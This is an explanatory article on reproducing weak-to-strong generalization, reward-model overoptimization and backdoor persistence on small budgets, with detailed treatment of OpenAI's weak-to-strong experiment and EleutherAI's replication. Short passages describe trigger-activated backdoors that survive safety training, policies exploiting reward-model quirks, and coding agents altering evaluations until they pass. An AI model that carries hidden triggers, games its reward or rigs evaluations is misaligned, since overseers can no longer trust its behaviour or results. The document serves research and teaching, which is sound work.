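# Reproducing weak-to-strong generalization, reward-model overoptimization and backdoor persistence on a small compute budget

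## Three findings and the ways an experiment can be scaled down

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Three of its best-known experimental findings date from 2022 to 2024, and all three required training language models. The first is that a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data. The second is that optimizing a model hard for a learned quality score eventually lowers its true quality. The third is that some hidden behaviours, triggered only by a particular string in the prompt, survive training meant to make the model safe.

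Replication means repeating an experiment to see whether its finding holds. A close replication keeps the original design, while a scaled-down one shrinks some part of it, usually because the person running it cannot afford the original.

### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Pretraining a useful model costs far more than a private budget allows, so small replications start from a pretrained model that a company has released for download.

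A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. In an example from Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a user asks for the capital of France. One of the model's continuations is a string of further quiz questions about England, Belgium and Italy, and another states that the capital of France is Paris. Suppose a person picks the second as the best. The simplest way to use that choice is supervised fine-tuning, which treats the chosen text as a training example and makes it more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second model. The developer collects many such choices, trains a reward model to predict them, and uses its scores to keep training the language model as it writes new responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

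A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, called a score. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In the usual formulation, if two responses score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance and a lead of two points to 88%. The next stage trains the language model on these scores, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and shifts the language model in small steps towards those that scored well.

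Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA update to that matrix trains two thin ones, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. This saves a lot of memory because training software stores several extra values for each number it updates.

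The last tool is a measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Researchers use the KL divergence. Take a model that can give only two answers, yes and no, and that starts at 50% each. After training it answers yes 90% of the time. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the results using the new probabilities as weights:

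0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model hasn't changed, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model went from answering yes half the time to always answering yes. It is much larger when the model moves towards something it almost never produced at the start. If yes went from 1% to 100%, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Over a long response, the contributions of the separate tokens add up.

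### The three findings

OpenAI was worried that people will have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studies this problem by analogy, with a small model in the place of the person. The small model, called the weak supervisor, labels some data, and a larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels, mistakes included. The student could simply learn to imitate the mistakes, as the paper points out, but it did better than that. In the headline result, a GPT-2-level supervisor brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is student minus weak, divided by ceiling minus weak, where the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. With accuracies of 60% for the supervisor, 70% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, PGR is 0.5. Measuring it takes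 three fine-tuning runs for each pair of models and each task.

A reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, and overoptimization happens when optimizing that proxy too hard lowers true quality. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a training run that looks healthy because reward is still climbing, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The model may have started producing long, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, or rare tokens that score highly because of a quirk in the reward model. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the proxy score also rises on held-out prompts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published formulas for the pattern in 2022, using a fixed, larger reward model, the gold reward, to stand in for true quality. Testing the claim means training a proxy and then optimizing against it at many strengths, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. PPO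 trains the language model further. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This avoids further training but can require many samples. Taking the best of 1,000 responses for each of 500 prompts means generating and scoring half a million responses.

A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when a particular string, the trigger, is in the prompt. It can be studied with a harmless behaviour, such as repeating a fixed phrase. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that some backdoors survive standard safety training, which is not aimed at the trigger. A backdoor's persistence is how much of the behaviour remains after that training. To measure it, an experimenter has to train the model once to insert the backdoor and again to try to remove it, counting how often the phrase appears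 before and after the second run, with and without the trigger. If the experimenter downloads a model that already has a backdoor, only the second run is needed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests that others follow up one part of the 2024 work by testing whether adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, really can make a backdoor worse, and how generally this happens.

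Many beginner exercises avoid all this training. ARENA, a widely used programme of coding exercises in AI safety, published a large new batch in early 2026, and in most of it learners probe, steer or question existing models. The batch covers model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a flaw so that researchers can study it, but learners mostly work with ones that other people made. The announcement, *New ARENA material*, describes exercises on training one's own only as a hope for the future.

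### Why people repeat an experiment

Someone learning to do this kind of research wants to build skill, and succeeds by finishing a piece of work that a teacher can check. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant favours having students recreate a paper's main figure, because this requires real engagement and is easy to verify. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, suggests in its *SWE AI safety project guide* that newcomers set aside 20 to 40 hours to reproduce one finding with a small tweak, and choose a paper with released code to stay near 20 hours. Richard Ngo is more cautious in *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research*. He advises people new to machine learning to start with something like image classification and leave reinforcement learning and alignment papers for later, and he warns that cherry-picked random seeds can make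 a published result hard to match.

Checking a pipeline is a narrower job, which requires that the code run from end to end and give numbers of a sensible size. BlueDot treats this as a project of its own, in which an engineer takes a paper's code, repairs what breaks and writes clearer instructions for the next person. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's walkthrough for running the code OpenAI released with the weak-to-strong paper, reports that getting it to run was not straightforward. *DIY RLHF* offers a pipeline that one user can complete alone, supplying the feedback that normally comes from crowdsourced workers.

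Testing the claim requires an experiment that could have contradicted it, and a working pipeline often does not provide one. When PPO runs correctly, the proxy reward rises whether or not overoptimization exists, because PPO is designed to raise it. The overoptimization finding is about the gold reward, so a learner who never measured that reward has not tested the finding. Similarly, a model that repeats its marker phrase on 99% of triggered prompts shows that the backdoor was inserted, but not whether it persists.

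Weak-to-strong results are easier to misread, because the code prints the same comparison that the claim is about. Suppose the supervisor scores 70% and the student 72% on 500 test questions. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the result is weak evidence that the student is better, even if the code ran without errors.

Failures are ambiguous too. If a learner's RLHF model turns out no better than the model it started from, the cause may be a bug, too little data, a model too small for the task, or a real limit of the method. A negative result therefore means little until the learner has checked the pipeline. Anthropic found that some backdoors survive, so one small model losing its backdoor does not contradict the finding, though many such losses would suggest that survival depends on special conditions.

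Coding agents have widened the gap. The Harvard teaching assistant required a meaningful spin-off partly to make students do more than run Claude Code on an existing codebase, and *New ARENA material* warns that an agent left to iterate may alter an evaluation until it passes. By 2026 Anthropic had nine AI agents running weak-to-strong experiments in parallel, each with its own research direction. Code that runs and produces a plausible graph is now easy to generate, so it is weaker evidence about the underlying finding.

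### What a learner can shrink

Almost every small replication cuts at least one of the following.

- Model size. This is usually the first thing to go. EleutherAI's *Weak to strong*, by a non-profit research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, models with half a billion and eight billion weights. A small model may lack the ability on which a finding depends. Small models can also be too alike: if the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling 80%, an error of one point in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5.
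- Data. Fewer training examples save time, and fewer test prompts save sampling. Cutting the test set mostly adds noise. Cutting the training set can change the phenomenon itself, since a reward model trained on few comparisons is a worse proxy and may be easier to exploit.
- Number of conditions. These are the tasks, model pairs, optimization strengths and controls. EleutherAI's group shrank the models but kept 21 datasets, which guards against a result that holds on one task by luck. Controls are the costliest thing to drop. Without a strong ceiling there is no PGR, and without untriggered prompts nobody can tell a backdoor from a model that repeats its phrase all the time.
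- Training method. LoRA can replace full fine-tuning, and best-of-n sampling can replace PPO. The substitutes are not guaranteed to behave alike. Elicit, an AI company that publishes the machine-learning reading list it gives new employees, includes a paper on LoRA and full fine-tuning with the subtitle "An Illusion of Equivalence".
- Number of random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data. Suppose a supervisor scores 70% and three seeds give students at 71%, 74% and 69%. The average gain is 1.3 points, but a learner who ran only the second seed would report four.
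- The judge of quality. A single user can replace many paid raters, and a small reward model can replace a large one. For a marker phrase the cheapest judge is also a very good one, because a program can search the output for the exact words. For overoptimization the judge is the heart of the experiment, and a gold model that shares the proxy's blind spots will miss the decline.

If a learner scales down several of these at once and gets a different result from the original, they cannot tell which reduction caused the difference. Scaling them down one at a time takes more runs, and a small budget limits how many are possible.

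### Courses and reading lists

Few curricula set these three papers as exercises. The clearest case is BlueDot's *Alignment project ideas*, an undated list for people on its alignment course, which suggests testing whether the weak-to-strong claims replicate with open-source models. It also suggests trying a wider range of tasks, or investigating how OpenAI chose the settings for the extra loss term that improved its results. Another suggestion is to build a version with less "pretraining leakage", which occurs if the student's pretraining text already contained human examples of the task and would make the supervisor's job unrealistically easy.

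Other courses and reading lists mostly treat the papers as reading or lecture material. Elicit's list puts the weak-to-strong paper in the third tier of its section on training, with no exercise attached, and the RLHF Book's course covers overoptimization in a lecture. Hilton posted a deep learning curriculum for language-model alignment in July 2022, three months before the overoptimization paper he co-wrote. Harvard's course focused on replication, but its entry homework was on a different finding. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Boaz Barak, who taught the course, asked applicants to replicate a variant of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data makes it behave badly much more widely.

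The computing budgets for these courses give an idea of the intended scale. Barak reimbursed up to $40 for the homework. Later in the term, students could claim about $50 per group for a small project and $500 for a final one, and most spent much less. BlueDot expects to grant $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 once there are promising results, and it suggests using the free graphics processor on Google Colab while waiting for a decision. By the time BlueDot announced an expansion of the scheme, it had made 77 grants totaling a little over $50,000. Most of them paid for computing and model access, including for replications of safety research, and were typically a few hundred dollars each.

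## The original weak-to-strong experiment

Later replications of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI released in December 2023, copy its procedure and compare their results with the original ones. These comparisons therefore depend on how OpenAI split its data, when it stopped training and how large the gap was between its weak and strong models.

### The three training runs

For each language task, the team split the training data in half. They trained the weak supervisor on one half with correct labels, then used it to predict the answers for the other half. They trained the strong student, a larger model, on those predictions, called weak labels. For the strong ceiling, they trained a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels.

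The split keeps the comparison fair because a supervisor would label the examples it trained on more accurately than its test score suggests. For the same reason, the team kept questions that shared a premise in the same half. The weak labels for these tasks were soft, meaning the student received the supervisor's probability, such as 60% yes, rather than just a yes or no.

The performance gap recovered compares the test scores of the three models:

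PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In a side experiment on images, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled pictures for training two newer networks. AlexNet scored 56.6%. A ResNet-50 scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so its PGR is 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. A larger network, a vision transformer, scored 64.2% and 74.9%, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. The vision transformer improved on AlexNet by nearly twice as many points as the ResNet-50 did, but its PGR is lower because its score with correct labels is so much higher. A PGR that falls as students get larger therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the students are getting worse.

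PGR can also be negative, if the student scores below its supervisor, and it is undefined when the supervisor and the ceiling score the same. Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keep the three runs and the formula. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses PGR to score methods that AI agents devised.

### Models and tasks

The models were base versions of the GPT-4 family, which had only been pretrained. They shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself.

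The team tested three kinds of task. The largest group was 22 public language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The team turned these into yes/no questions, splitting each multiple-choice question into one item per candidate answer and asking the model whether that answer was correct. They balanced the classes, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. Each model trained for two passes over the data, or less if its agreement with the weak labels on a separate validation set peaked earlier.

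In the chess task, the model had to write the best first move of a puzzle from lichess.org. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student on another 50,000, and the test set held 5,000. The reward-modelling task used the private comparison data that ChatGPT's reward models were trained on.

The team checked its methods against correct labels many times during development, which risks overfitting the methods to those labels. To limit this risk, the team held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project. Someone who repeats the experiment on a single dataset and adjusts settings after each look at the test score has no held-out data to guard against overfitting.

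### What plain fine-tuning achieved

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of model sizes tested. On the language tasks, the PGR stayed above 20% even when very weak supervisors were paired with students trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

The chess results were less encouraging. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between the models was small, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, and with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero. The pretraining data contained chess games, so the models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. In some cases, a student trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this because its formula leaves out the student's performance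 before fine-tuning. Any replication could add that measurement as a control with little extra compute.

The students recovered only about 10% of the gap on reward modelling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the models were fairly close in size. Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align their models, and the team took the result as a sign that plain RLHF may scale poorly to models more capable than people.

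### The confidence loss

The team's remedy for copied mistakes was an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The student's own answer, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target, and α sets the weight given to the student's own answer.

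The formula amounts to training on a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5, so f̂_t(x) = 1. With α = 0 the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards "no". With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but doesn't change its answer. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's confidence in "yes", despite the supervisor's label.

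The team used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, because early on the student has barely learned what the task is and rewarding confidence would mostly reinforce its guesses. They also reset t for every batch so that exactly half of the examples fell above it. Otherwise a student could become confident by answering "yes" to everything. This adjustment usually made little difference, but in a few cases the effect was large. It assumes balanced classes, so anyone using an unbalanced dataset has to change it.

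The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little when the supervisor and student were close in size. When OpenAI announced *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it acknowledged that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. A small reproduction could therefore find no benefit from the confidence loss and still be consistent with the original.

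On chess, the team trained a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next, and this improved PGR most for the larger students. On reward modelling, it first trained the models to continue the dataset's conversations, ignoring which response people had preferred, and this raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Many other ideas, including stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, brought no significant improvement. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very poor (around 60% accurate).

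### Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorized its training examples, often after seeing them several times. Here a student can overfit before seeing any example twice, because it learns the supervisor's pattern of errors. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In practice, when the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the true labels often rose and then started to fall well before the end of a single pass, while with a small gap accuracy usually kept rising.

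The team estimated the damage from training too long by picking the checkpoint where the student scored best on the true test labels. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than choosing the checkpoint with the weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls this "cheating", and it isn't a legitimate method, because the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody has correct labels to consult. The best score is also slightly inflated, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. A learner can easily make this mistake by accident by saving the student every hundred steps and reporting the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which could make the reported PGR 10 or 15 points too high.

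How often a student agrees with its supervisor helps show whether it has copied the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly those 70%. In many cases, the team's plainly fine-tuned students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the errors. The confidence loss reduced this copying. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to imitate and trained on the same objective.

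### Why a student can beat its teacher

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that would otherwise score 60% but reaches 75% after learning from a supervisor that scores 70%. One explanation is that the two models have complementary knowledge, so the weak labels add to what the student already knew.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise result for a simpler case. Their models predict a number, such as an essay's grade, and error means the average squared difference. The student keeps its pretrained network frozen and trains only a final layer. They showed that

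student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions once training is over. The student improves by at least as much as it still disagrees.

Suppose two essays both deserve a 5, and the student's frozen network represents them identically, so it must give them the same grade. The supervisor gives them 4 and 8. The single grade that best fits those labels is 6. The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the student's is 1, and the misfit between the student's grades and the supervisor's is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student can't reproduce the supervisor's inconsistency between the two essays, but it does learn the supervisor's average leniency of one point.

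The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point in space. The student can reach some region of that space, and training finds the point in the region closest to the supervisor. The region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

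The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires that the error is squared error, the student's options form a convex set, the student can represent the truth, and training finds the exact best fit. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two by adding error terms, but OpenAI's main experiments also violated the first two, since they updated whole networks, mostly on yes/no questions. The theorem also gives no guarantee if the student is flexible enough to fit every weak label, because the misfit is then zero. It covers only the disagreement that remains after the best possible fit, so it doesn't apply to a student that disagrees merely because it trained badly.

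The theory is easy to test when its assumptions hold. The paper's simulations ran on a laptop without a GPU in under two hours, and the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. On some real chemistry data, however, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative. An upper limit on error can't be negative, so the extra terms can't always be negligible.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. Its guarantee requires the student to be a weighted mix of many final layers and to minimize the KL divergence in the opposite direction from ordinary training, so it still doesn't cover the standard experiment.

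*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a different explanation, based on which mistakes a student is able to copy. It assumes that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, and that the student usually treats neighbours alike. A student that copies a mistake will then usually get the neighbours wrong too, which training discourages. In the paper's example, a crude supervisor labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and do no better than the supervisor, but one built on a pretrained representation of whole sentences improves on it.

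OpenAI's tests with artificial errors fit this account. The team randomly flipped correct labels until their accuracy matched a weak model's. Students trained on these labels did substantially better than the labels themselves, because random flips have no pattern to learn. The team also built supervisors from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could imitate them perfectly, and students barely improved on these supervisors. Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can therefore lead to very different PGRs, and a replication that simulates a weak supervisor by adding random noise makes the problem much easier than the original.

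Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student classifier's loss can be lower than its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training the student on weak labels reduces that disagreement and therefore how much the student can improve on its supervisor, which is consistent with the overfitting OpenAI saw.

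These results depend on what the student learned in pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but the ability to do so emerged abruptly as pretraining continued. Other theoretical work finds gains without pretraining under special conditions, but for language models, too little pretraining of the student could be enough to cause a negative result.

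### Two ways the analogy falls short

The team named two respects in which using a small model in place of a person may make the results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used the term "imitation saliency" for one difference between its experiment and humans supervising stronger models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text, so copying a human supervisor's errors could be easy for them. OpenAI's student models had no comparable practice in predicting small language models, and the largest students were the worst at copying errors. The team tested an extreme case of easy imitation by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. Most of the effect disappeared, with the average PGR falling from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain fine-tuning and from around 0.8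 to 0.05 under the confidence loss.

The other is pretraining leakage. For instance, the pretraining text probably contained science questions similar to those in one of the datasets. Nobody can write such examples for abilities that exceed human ones, so those abilities might be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, because its students had pretrained on unlabeled images and still recovered roughly half of the gap. But it's a single image task, and it doesn't show how much leakage inflated the language results.

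### Results that depend on the largest gaps

An individual can't recreate a ten-million-fold range of compute within one model family. The Pythia models, all trained on the same text, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, a factor of about 170. Pairing models from different families can widen the gap, but then architecture and pretraining data change along with size, whereas OpenAI's series held them constant.

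A small-budget reproduction can't reach the best-known result, the rise from 25% to nearly 80%. That rise occurred at the widest gap between supervisor and student, with GPT-4 as the student, and the original paper gives no reason to expect it from small models. The sharp mid-training decline in accuracy also occurred at large gaps. The chess trend came from private models, and the reward-modelling figure came from private models and private data, so repeating either experiment with public substitutes would test a similar claim but not the same one.

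The basic claim is easier to test on a small budget. Students beat their supervisors even when the gap between the two models is small, so a person with two modest open models can check whether plain fine-tuning on weak labels gives a gain. OpenAI's team often used even less compute by freezing both models and training only a final classification layer on each. This scored lower than full fine-tuning but showed similar trends, and the team used it to try out ideas quickly. The AlexNet experiment also trains only a final layer on frozen networks. One person could repeat it more closely than any other part of the paper, because it needs only published networks and 50,000 labelled images, 40,000 for training the final layer and 10,000 for testing.

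## Weak-to-strong training on small open models

OpenAI released code with the weak-to-strong paper, so the cheapest way to repeat the experiment is to run that code on the smallest models it supports. A walkthrough for beginners does this and reports the numbers. EleutherAI wrote its own version, based partly on OpenAI's, and used it on larger models and many more tasks. Students outperformed their supervisors in both cases, but only EleutherAI's result is good evidence that the effect exists at small scale.

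### GPT-2 teaching GPT-2-medium

The walkthrough's author rented one graphics card with 48 GB of memory and ran the example command supplied with the code for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It uses GPT-2 (124 million weights) and GPT-2-medium (355 million). The command first trains each model on correct labels. It then trains a student for every pairing in which the student is at least as large as the supervisor, which makes five models in all:

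| Model | Source of its labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (the supervisor) | correct labels | 0.650 |
| GPT-2-medium (the ceiling) | correct labels | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.652 |
| GPT-2-medium (the student) | GPT-2 | 0.655 |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-medium | 0.689 |

The default task comes from *SciQ*, a dataset of science exam questions. The code presents each question once, with either the correct answer or a wrong one, and the model judges whether the answer is right. The 11,679 training questions are split evenly between the supervisor and the student, about 5,840 each.

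The code stops with an error when run with newer versions of its libraries. The fix is to add `safe_serialization=False` to the line in `train.py` that saves a trained model. The library then writes the older file format that the script expects when it reloads a model. Installing the listed requirements doesn't guarantee a working setup, because they allow any 4.x release of the transformers library from 4.36 onwards. Anyone who gets the code running should record the exact library versions.

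The result for the pair of interest is

PGR = (0.655 − 0.650) / (0.699 − 0.650) = 0.005 / 0.049 ≈ 0.10

On a test of 1,000 questions, the larger student got five more right than its supervisor. This is little evidence that its extra size helped, because scores also differed by a few questions when the student and supervisor were the same size. A GPT-2 student got two more right than its GPT-2 supervisor, and a GPT-2-medium student got ten fewer right than its GPT-2-medium supervisor.

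### The standard error of PGR

PGR is a ratio of two differences, and small errors in the accuracies can change it a lot. Suppose the measured accuracy of one model is slightly too high, by an amount e:

- If it is the student's, PGR rises by e/gap, where the gap is ceiling minus weak.
- If it is the supervisor's, PGR falls by about (1 − PGR) · e/gap. The supervisor's accuracy appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the two effects partly cancel.
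- If it is the ceiling's, PGR falls by about PGR · e/gap.

When the three errors are independent, their squares add:

Var(PGR) = [σs² + (1 − PGR)² σw² + PGR² σc²] / gap²

Here σs, σw and σc are the standard errors of the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies. The squared standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is p(1 − p)/n. With n = 1,000 and the accuracies in the table, this is 0.000226 for the student, 0.000228 for the supervisor and 0.000210 for the ceiling. The term in brackets is then 0.000412, and dividing its square root, 0.0203, by the gap of 0.049 gives a standard error of about 0.41.

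The measured PGR is therefore 0.10 with a standard error of 0.41, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.9. The student could have done much worse than its supervisor, matched it, or nearly reached the ceiling. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 0.2, the same test would give a standard error of about 0.10. Getting that standard error with the current gap would take a test set of about 17,000 questions.

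OpenAI's script uses up to 10,000 test questions by default, but SciQ's test set has exactly 1,000, so the script tests on all of them.

Assuming independent errors overstates the standard error of PGR, because all three models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, all three accuracies drop together and the differences between them change less. When the three accuracies have about the same standard error and every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their per-question scores, the standard error of PGR is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 0.41 to 0.29, and a correlation of 0.75 would reduce it to about 0.21, which is still twice the measured PGR.

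The script saves every model's answer to every test question, so a learner can use the bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. This means drawing 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 test questions, with repeats allowed, and recomputing all three accuracies and the PGR on that draw. The standard deviation of PGR over a few thousand draws estimates its standard error with the correlations included. The bootstrap accounts for the choice of questions but not for the randomness of training, which takes several seeds to measure.

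The image experiment in the same repository gives a much more precise result. Its README reports an accuracy of 56.6% for AlexNet, 66.6% for a vision transformer trained on AlexNet's labels, and 74.0% for the same network trained on correct labels. The PGR is therefore 10.0/17.4, or 0.57. The standard error is only about 0.03, because there are 10,000 test images and the gap is 17 points. OpenAI's paper reported a PGR of 0.42 for the same two networks. The two results differ by several standard errors, so the difference probably comes from training settings rather than chance. The README says that the released code doesn't use exactly the paper's settings, but gives similar results when the gap in model size is large and the user runs several seeds. The GPT-2 run had a threefold difference in size and used one seed.

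### EleutherAI's 25 datasets

The next step is to train a larger student, but this is hard on a small budget because the released code updates every weight. According to comments in the code, a student with 7 billion weights probably needs many graphics cards. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* built on this code in 2025 and trained a student with 14 billion weights on a machine with eight A100s, which are large data-centre cards.

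EleutherAI avoided most of that expense by using LoRA with rank-8 updates. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many weights. The team used 25 datasets, made up of the original paper's language datasets and some additions. The data for each task had four parts: the two training sets of the original design, a test set with correct labels, and a validation set with the supervisor's labels for deciding when to stop training.

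The team trained the student for three passes over the data and kept the version that best matched the supervisor's labels on the validation set. The team did not use the correct labels to make that choice.

EleutherAI scored models by ROC AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't change if a model becomes equally more inclined to answer "yes" on every example. A student therefore can't raise its AUC just by correcting its supervisor's bias towards one answer, though doing so would raise its accuracy. Because the metrics differ, EleutherAI's PGR values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

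On four datasets, all three models scored above 0.999, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. If each result were a coin flip, all 21 would be positive about once in two million tries. The datasets aren't fully independent, since two are versions of SciQ with and without a supporting passage, but chance is still a very poor explanation. The main advantage over the GPT-2 run is that no single dataset has to be convincing on its own.

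EleutherAI's standard recipe already included the confidence loss, OpenAI's extra term that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers. In EleutherAI's comparison, training with this term did better than plain training on 16 of 21 datasets. If the term made no difference, the probability of 16 or more wins would be about 0.013. But EleutherAI used two tests that account for the size of each difference, which gave p = 0.135 (paired t-test) and p = 0.079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The differences on the five datasets where the term did worse must therefore have been fairly large compared with the wins. EleutherAI called the evidence for a benefit weak, which seems right, and noted that OpenAI's curves show little effect for models of about these sizes.

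OpenAI's released code schedules the term differently from the paper. In the code, the weight on the student's own answers climbs to 0.05 during the first tenth of training and then jumps to 0.5, whereas the paper describes a steady rise over the first fifth.

EleutherAI also tried several ways to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training. The group used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels, and repeated the cycle once. This didn't help consistently, and neither did a loss that penalized uncertain predictions or one that skipped examples on which the student was already confident.

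The remaining attempts used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. EleutherAI trained the probes on activations from the middle of Llama to predict the supervisor's labels, hoping that a simple classifier would learn the real task but not the supervisor's odd mistakes. The group tested the probes directly as classifiers, used them to discard the roughly 10% of labels that differed most from their predictions, and used them to replace the labels entirely. All three approaches did poorly compared with ordinary training, and a few PGRs were too low to appear on the graph.

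But the probes occasionally beat the ordinary student on individual datasets, so someone who tested only one of those datasets could have reported a successful new method.

### The problem of two model families

Different companies trained Qwen and Llama on different text, so some of the gain could have come from the difference in training data rather than from Llama's size.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* followed EleutherAI's setup on 15 tasks, with 12 pairs made from four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 75.1% before training and 82.5% after, and the ceilings 86.3%. From these averages, the trained students recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisors and the ceilings, a PGR of 0.46.

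Before training each student, the researchers measured how much its mistakes overlapped with the supervisor's, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained more on tasks where the overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

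The trained students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. They had learned some things from the supervisor, in addition to whatever existing knowledge the training had drawn out. So two models from different families, which tend to get different questions wrong, could show a larger gain than two models of the same sizes from one family.

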